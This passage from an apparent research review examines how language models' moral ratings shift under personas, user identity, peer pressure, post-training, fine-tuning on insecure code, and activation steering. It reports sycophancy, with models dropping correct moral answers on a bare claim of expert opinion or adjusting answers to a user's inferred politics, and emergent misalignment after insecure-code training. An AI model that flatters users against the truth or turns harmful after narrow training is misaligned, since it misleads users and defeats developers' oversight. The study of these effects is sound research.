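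Resistance to distant views is less dramatic when measured in points. A model at 6 would move by 0.6 to 1 point if given an argument for 4, and by about 0.3 to 1 point if given an argument for 2. The argument for 2 moves the model about as far or less, even though that view is twice as far away. On 17 factual questions, distance made no reliable difference in three of the four models tested, so the effect may be specific to questions without a correct answer. It is an open question whether models treat a verdict on cruelty like a dilemma or like a fact.

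The stated source of a view also mattered. When the prompt described a rating that GPT-4o had not chosen as the model's own earlier answer, GPT-4o came to prefer that rating in 91 percent of cases. The rate was 44 percent when the prompt attributed the rating to the user and 17 percent when it attributed the rating to another AI. These gaps were much smaller in the newer models, at most 28 points between the model's own answer and the user's. In a third experiment, three other copies of the model all argued against its verdict. The two weakest models gave up their original position in 91.5 percent of cases and the five stronger ones in 41.5 percent.

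In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models two-option questions that have an official answer, then told them, without giving a reason, that experts or a majority favored the option they hadn't chosen. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark that covers commonsense morality, justice, duties and virtues. The table gives averages for the strongest wording.

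| Questions | Correct at first | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% |
| Moral | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% |

Models followed good advice more often than bad on factual questions, but on moral questions they followed both equally often, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

The 50.3 percent in the first column is almost exactly what guessing between two options would produce, which suggests a simpler explanation. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, its "correct" and "wrong" answers are two random halves of the same set, and advice to switch should work equally well on both. This would be true even of a model with firm moral views that happen to differ from the benchmark's. Even GPT-4o got only 48.6 percent of the moral questions right, compared with 84.7 percent of the factual ones.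 Such a low score on commonsense morality may mean there is a problem with the questions or with how they were converted into two options.

The study shows that a bare claim about expert or majority opinion can reverse many moral verdicts, although the rate depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o changed 13 percent of its "correct" moral answers and GPT-4o mini changed 68 percent. ETHICS includes some acts that most people would call plainly wrong, so the data could be used to test whether models change their verdicts on those acts less often, but the published averages don't separate them from the harder cases.

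## Why some values move more than others

Care and fairness may change less than loyalty, authority and purity because of the text models learn from, the later training that turns them into assistants, the rules developers write, or how models represent moral concerns internally. The evidence best supports a combination of the first two. The text seems to make every model associate certain people with authority and purity, while the later training seems to affect how far care and fairness change.

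The explanations overlap, since developers apply their rules through training, and training changes the internal representations. But they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training text | Models from every company shift most on the values that writers associate with a group, even before any later training. |
| Later training | Care and fairness are steadier in the finished assistant than in the raw model, by an amount that depends on the company. |
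| Written rules | Answers stay fixed where a rule fixes them, vary where the rules leave room, and change when the rules change. |
| Internal representation | The foundations that move most under identity cues are also the easiest to change from inside the model. |

### What models learn from text

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Writers who describe a devout character often mention chastity and obedience, so a model that plays such a character is likely to rate purity and authority highly. Costa and colleagues favor this explanation for moral susceptibility (how much a model's ratings differ between personas). They suggest that the differences reflect patterns in how text describes people's moral traits, and that later training leaves these patterns largely intact.

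The best evidence for this view is that the binding foundations varied more than care and fairness in all 15 models, from six companies.

The text models learn from explains the results for care less well. Americans exaggerate how far apart liberals and conservatives are on care, so a model that had absorbed only their stereotypes should portray conservatives as uncaring. Yet the models in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' study rated care almost the same in both political roles. Either something else keeps the models' care ratings steady, or their tendency to agree with everything when playing a conservative hides a drop.

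Running the persona benchmark on models that have had only pretraining would test this directly. All 15 models in the benchmark are finished assistants, so their answers reflect both pretraining and later training.

### Training models to be agreeable and harmless

Developers call the later stages of training post-training, and Timoneda describes the two main steps. In instruction tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good responses. A raw model asked for the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, and the paired examples teach it to answer "Paris". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the second model predicts will rank highly.

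Training on annotators' feedback can push a model in two directions. Annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with its users. Their feedback has also made models less likely to give socially undesirable answers, which should discourage a model from excusing cruelty. On income tax, only the pressure to agree is strong. When a user sympathizes with Nazism, the two pressures conflict, and the one against offensive answers seems to be stronger. This would explain why the same model adapts to users on contested questions but not on settled ones.

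The account is plausible, but it applies mainly to user identities. When a model is assigned a persona, its task is to give someone else's opinion, and an annotator might well prefer the answer that portrays the character accurately.

### Does pre-training set how far values move?

Costa and colleagues conclude that pre-training mainly determines susceptibility and that post-training mainly determines robustness (how closely a model repeats its own answer for the same persona). They base this on how much of the variation between models comes from the model family, such as Claude or Llama:

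share explained by family = variation between the family averages / total variation between models

The share is 96 percent for robustness and 54 percent for susceptibility. To test whether chance could produce these shares, the researchers randomly reassigned the 15 models to the six families many times. Almost no reassignment produced a share as high as 96 percent, but 13.7 percent produced at least 54 percent (p = 0.137).

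The paper's claim that susceptibility "shows no family dependence" is too strong, because the test could easily miss a real effect. It covers only 15 models in six families, and five of the families contain only two models. If models were assigned to families at random, family would explain an average of (6 − 1) / (15 − 1), or 36 percent, of the variance. The observed share would have to reach about 66 percent to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

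Comparing model families also leaves it uncertain which training stage is responsible. Models in a family usually share both pre-training text and post-training methods, so a large family effect could come from either stage. Similar susceptibility across families isn't clear evidence for pre-training either, because companies also copy each other's post-training methods.

The share of variation in susceptibility that model family explains differs widely between foundations. The next table gives this share for each foundation, calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

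| Foundation | Share explained by family |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 88% |
| Care | 76% |
| Purity | 46% |
| Loyalty | 25% |
| Authority | 22% |

For care and fairness, the share is far above the 36 percent that chance would produce on average, while for loyalty and authority it is below 36 percent. Companies therefore seem to differ in how much care and fairness vary in their models, but not in how much loyalty and authority do. We would expect this if common patterns in text moved the binding foundations in every model, while each company's own training limited how much care and fairness moved.

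These calculations come from a small sample, and the two Llama 4 models strongly affect the results. They have the lowest susceptibility on both care (0.32 and 0.45, compared with an average of 0.63) and fairness. Without them, model family explains 58 percent of the variation for care and 70 percent for fairness, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Some of the family effect may also be a ceiling effect.

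Harmlessness training doesn't seem to keep care ratings stable across personas in any simple way. Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, in which the model repeatedly criticizes its own answers against written principles, yet the two Claude models' susceptibility on care is about average, at 0.68 and 0.60. The Llama models are the steadiest. Costa and colleagues conjecture that Claude learns from the self-criticism how people with different values reason. This would explain why Claude changes its ratings between personas and repeats them almost exactly for the same persona, but nobody has tested it.

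### Training a model on insecure code

Extra training can change a model's moral profile even if the training examples have nothing to do with morality. Costa and Vicente trained one copy each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes, and a second copy of each on secure code. The insecure examples made the models worse far beyond programming. On eight open-ended questions, GPT-4o rated the alignment of GPT-4.1's answers at 93 out of 100 before the training on insecure code and 42 after it. The other three models lost between 25 and 35 points.

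The researchers then gave the models the MFQ without a persona. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, scores for the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) rose toward those for care and fairness, which stayed high, so all five scores became nearly equal. Qwen3 changed in the same way but less, while Qwen3.5 kept clear differences between the foundations, with lower scores on purity. A model's usual preference for care and fairness over the binding foundations therefore depends on its training and can largely disappear after one training pass through a set of code examples.

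The experiment also shows that a high care score on the MFQ is not good evidence that a model is committed to avoiding harm. GPT-4.1 still rated care highly when its answers to open questions had become much more harmful.

The profiles may be flat because the retrained models agree with almost everything. When GPT-4o answered in character, the share of 0 and 5 ratings rose from 19 percent to 73 percent after the insecure training and to 48 percent after the secure training. Costa and Vicente checked that GPT-4o could still follow the answer format by having it look up numbers in a table, and it got all 300 right. This rules out a general failure to follow instructions, but the model could still have a habit of choosing the highest rating.

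The researchers also tested whether the flat profile matches a villain's. They had the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 play eight cruel characters, including a hedge-fund executive who sees compassion as weakness and a prison guard who believes suffering is the only way to control people. Care and fairness were consistently low in these roles, even when loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale. The insecure training left care and fairness high and raised the other scores, so the retrained models weren't simply playing a villain.

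These roles also add a type of character missing from the persona benchmark, whose 100 characters include nobody meant to be cruel. Models rate care much lower when playing a cruel character. But the descriptions nearly dictate the answers, since a character who despises compassion can hardly rate it highly.

Costa and Vicente's results show that later training can change susceptibility by as much as released models differ, which weakens the claim that pre-training sets it. The insecure training raised susceptibility by 37 to 112 percent, while the most susceptible of the 15 released models exceeds the least susceptible by about 60 percent.

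Training at a lower learning rate, which makes each example change the model less, had a much smaller effect. Three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, raised susceptibility by only 4 to 16 percent. Good medical advice lowered it by 2 percent in one model and 13 percent in the other. Ordinary post-training may therefore leave most of a model's susceptibility intact, as Costa and colleagues believe, even though harsher training can change it.

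### Developers' written rules

Developers also write down how their assistants should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Annotators apply such rules, together with their own judgment, when they rank answers. According to Timoneda, developers can also add instructions, classifiers and filters after training.

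These later layers can change what users see without changing the model. Urman and Makhortykh, cited by Timoneda, found that Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. In the test on American election races, Grok and GPT named candidates when used through the developer interface, but their consumer versions declined to.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, explains that the model should follow instructions from OpenAI first, then from developers, then from users. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines within limits set by platform-level rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that the previous version kept some rules outside this order.

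On political topics, the December 18, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in force during Timoneda's experiment, has the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". OpenAI's 2026 article also lists a fixed concern among the company's goals: "Prevent our models from causing serious harm to users or others".

This arrangement resembles the stable-core hypothesis because it has limits that no user can lift and defaults that any user can adjust. But a limit on causing harm doesn't determine how highly a model rates compassion on a questionnaire while playing a character. OpenAI also writes that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously" and that models should instead follow the order of priority among instructions. If training works as intended, a model that keeps refusing to cause harm may be following a rule, whatever else it values.

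The rules Timoneda examined don't cover the behavior the experiment measured. Neither the December 2025 Model Spec nor Anthropic's November 13, 2025 post on political even-handedness explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. A model that agrees with each user's view on abortion could comply with "Don't have an agenda" in a narrow sense, since it isn't pushing an agenda of its own.

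Anthropic's even-handedness test has a similar gap, because it doesn't tell the model the user's politics. It gives the model pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions, compares the answers, and measures how often the model refuses. A model could get a perfect score and still answer conservatives more often than liberals when it knows their politics.

OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec, so Timoneda's finding about the gap may not hold for the current version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect answers to users who deny climate change. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another revision on October 29.

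Timoneda explains the gap by the drawbacks developers face with each kind of answer. Journalists can quote a partisan answer as the company's position, users may see an assistant that agrees with everyone as manipulative, and a refusal is unhelpful. Agreeing with users about pizza has no drawback. On climate change and Nazism, a developer can defend a firm answer with evidence or a widely shared norm. On abortion, every option has a drawback, so Timoneda expects different companies to make different choices.

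Developers' rules also mostly target behavior that someone can see in a single conversation. A user who gets a refusal can't tell that someone with other views got an answer, so developers have less reason to write rules about such differences.

The results broadly match these predictions, but training text would also produce much of the same pattern, because most writing about Nazism condemns it. Differences between companies are better evidence of developers' influence, because their models probably learned from much of the same public text. xAI had presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too progressive, and Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives on abortion and played down climate change to skeptics. Stated neutrality was a poorer guide to behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both claim it, but GPT-5.5 moved toward users on both sides, and Claude answered strong conservatives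 seven times as often as strong liberals.

### Separate directions for each foundation

Researchers can also look for the foundations inside a model. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven open-weight models, each in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and recorded the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while reading a text. Each foundation then got a direction:

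direction = (average activations for the foundation's scenarios − average activations for the comparison scenarios), scaled to length 1

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for loyalty scenarios and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). The further a new text's activations lie along this direction, the more the model represents the text as about loyalty.

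Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. In all seven raw models, which have had no post-training, each of the five directions separated texts about its foundation from texts about ordinary social conventions. This is good evidence that moral distinctions form during pre-training.

The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. For authority, the best-represented foundation, the median was 0.39. If the scores of both groups of texts are normally distributed, a random text about authority scores higher than a random comparison text about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the layer of each model with the largest separation. Because the comparison was with social conventions, the figures alone don't show how distinct the five foundations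 are from each other.

Post-training changed the directions differently in each model family. It made care 0.35 standard deviations more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and purity 0.25 more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. Yu and colleagues describe this as selective rewiring of an existing structure. These differences fit the finding that how much care varies between personas depends partly on which company made the model. Care, the foundation that gained most in Llama 3.1 8B, also varies unusually little between personas in later Llama models, but this could be a coincidence.

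To test whether the directions affect answers, the researchers added a multiple of each one to the activations while the model answered the MFQ-2:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A positive strength raised the foundation's score and a negative strength lowered it. The score changed almost in proportion to the strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. At least 12 of the 14 models must therefore have responded this way for care, which means their care scores are not fixed internally.

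The shifts were small compared with those from personas. After post-training, Llama 3.1 8B's scores changed by about 1.4 points per unit of strength, where a strength of 1 means that the added direction is as large as the activations. The models kept their general abilities only up to a strength of 0.2, which gives a shift of about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In Greco and colleagues' study, a persona's religion moved its purity score by 1.5 points on the same questionnaire, although they used other models. Describing a person to a model probably changes much more inside it than adding a single direction does.

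Post-training also made Llama 3.1 8B about three times and Mistral 7B about 20 times as responsive to these interventions, but it made the four Qwen models two to four times less responsive. Changing the foundations shifted the models' answers about their own politics too, and the binding foundations were linked to conservatism, as they are in people.

Yu and colleagues didn't use identity cues in these tests, so the results don't show which directions a cue such as "You are politically conservative" would activate. How distinctly a raw model represents a foundation also doesn't predict how far personas move it. Authority was the most distinct foundation in the raw models and loyalty the least, but personas move both by almost the same amount.
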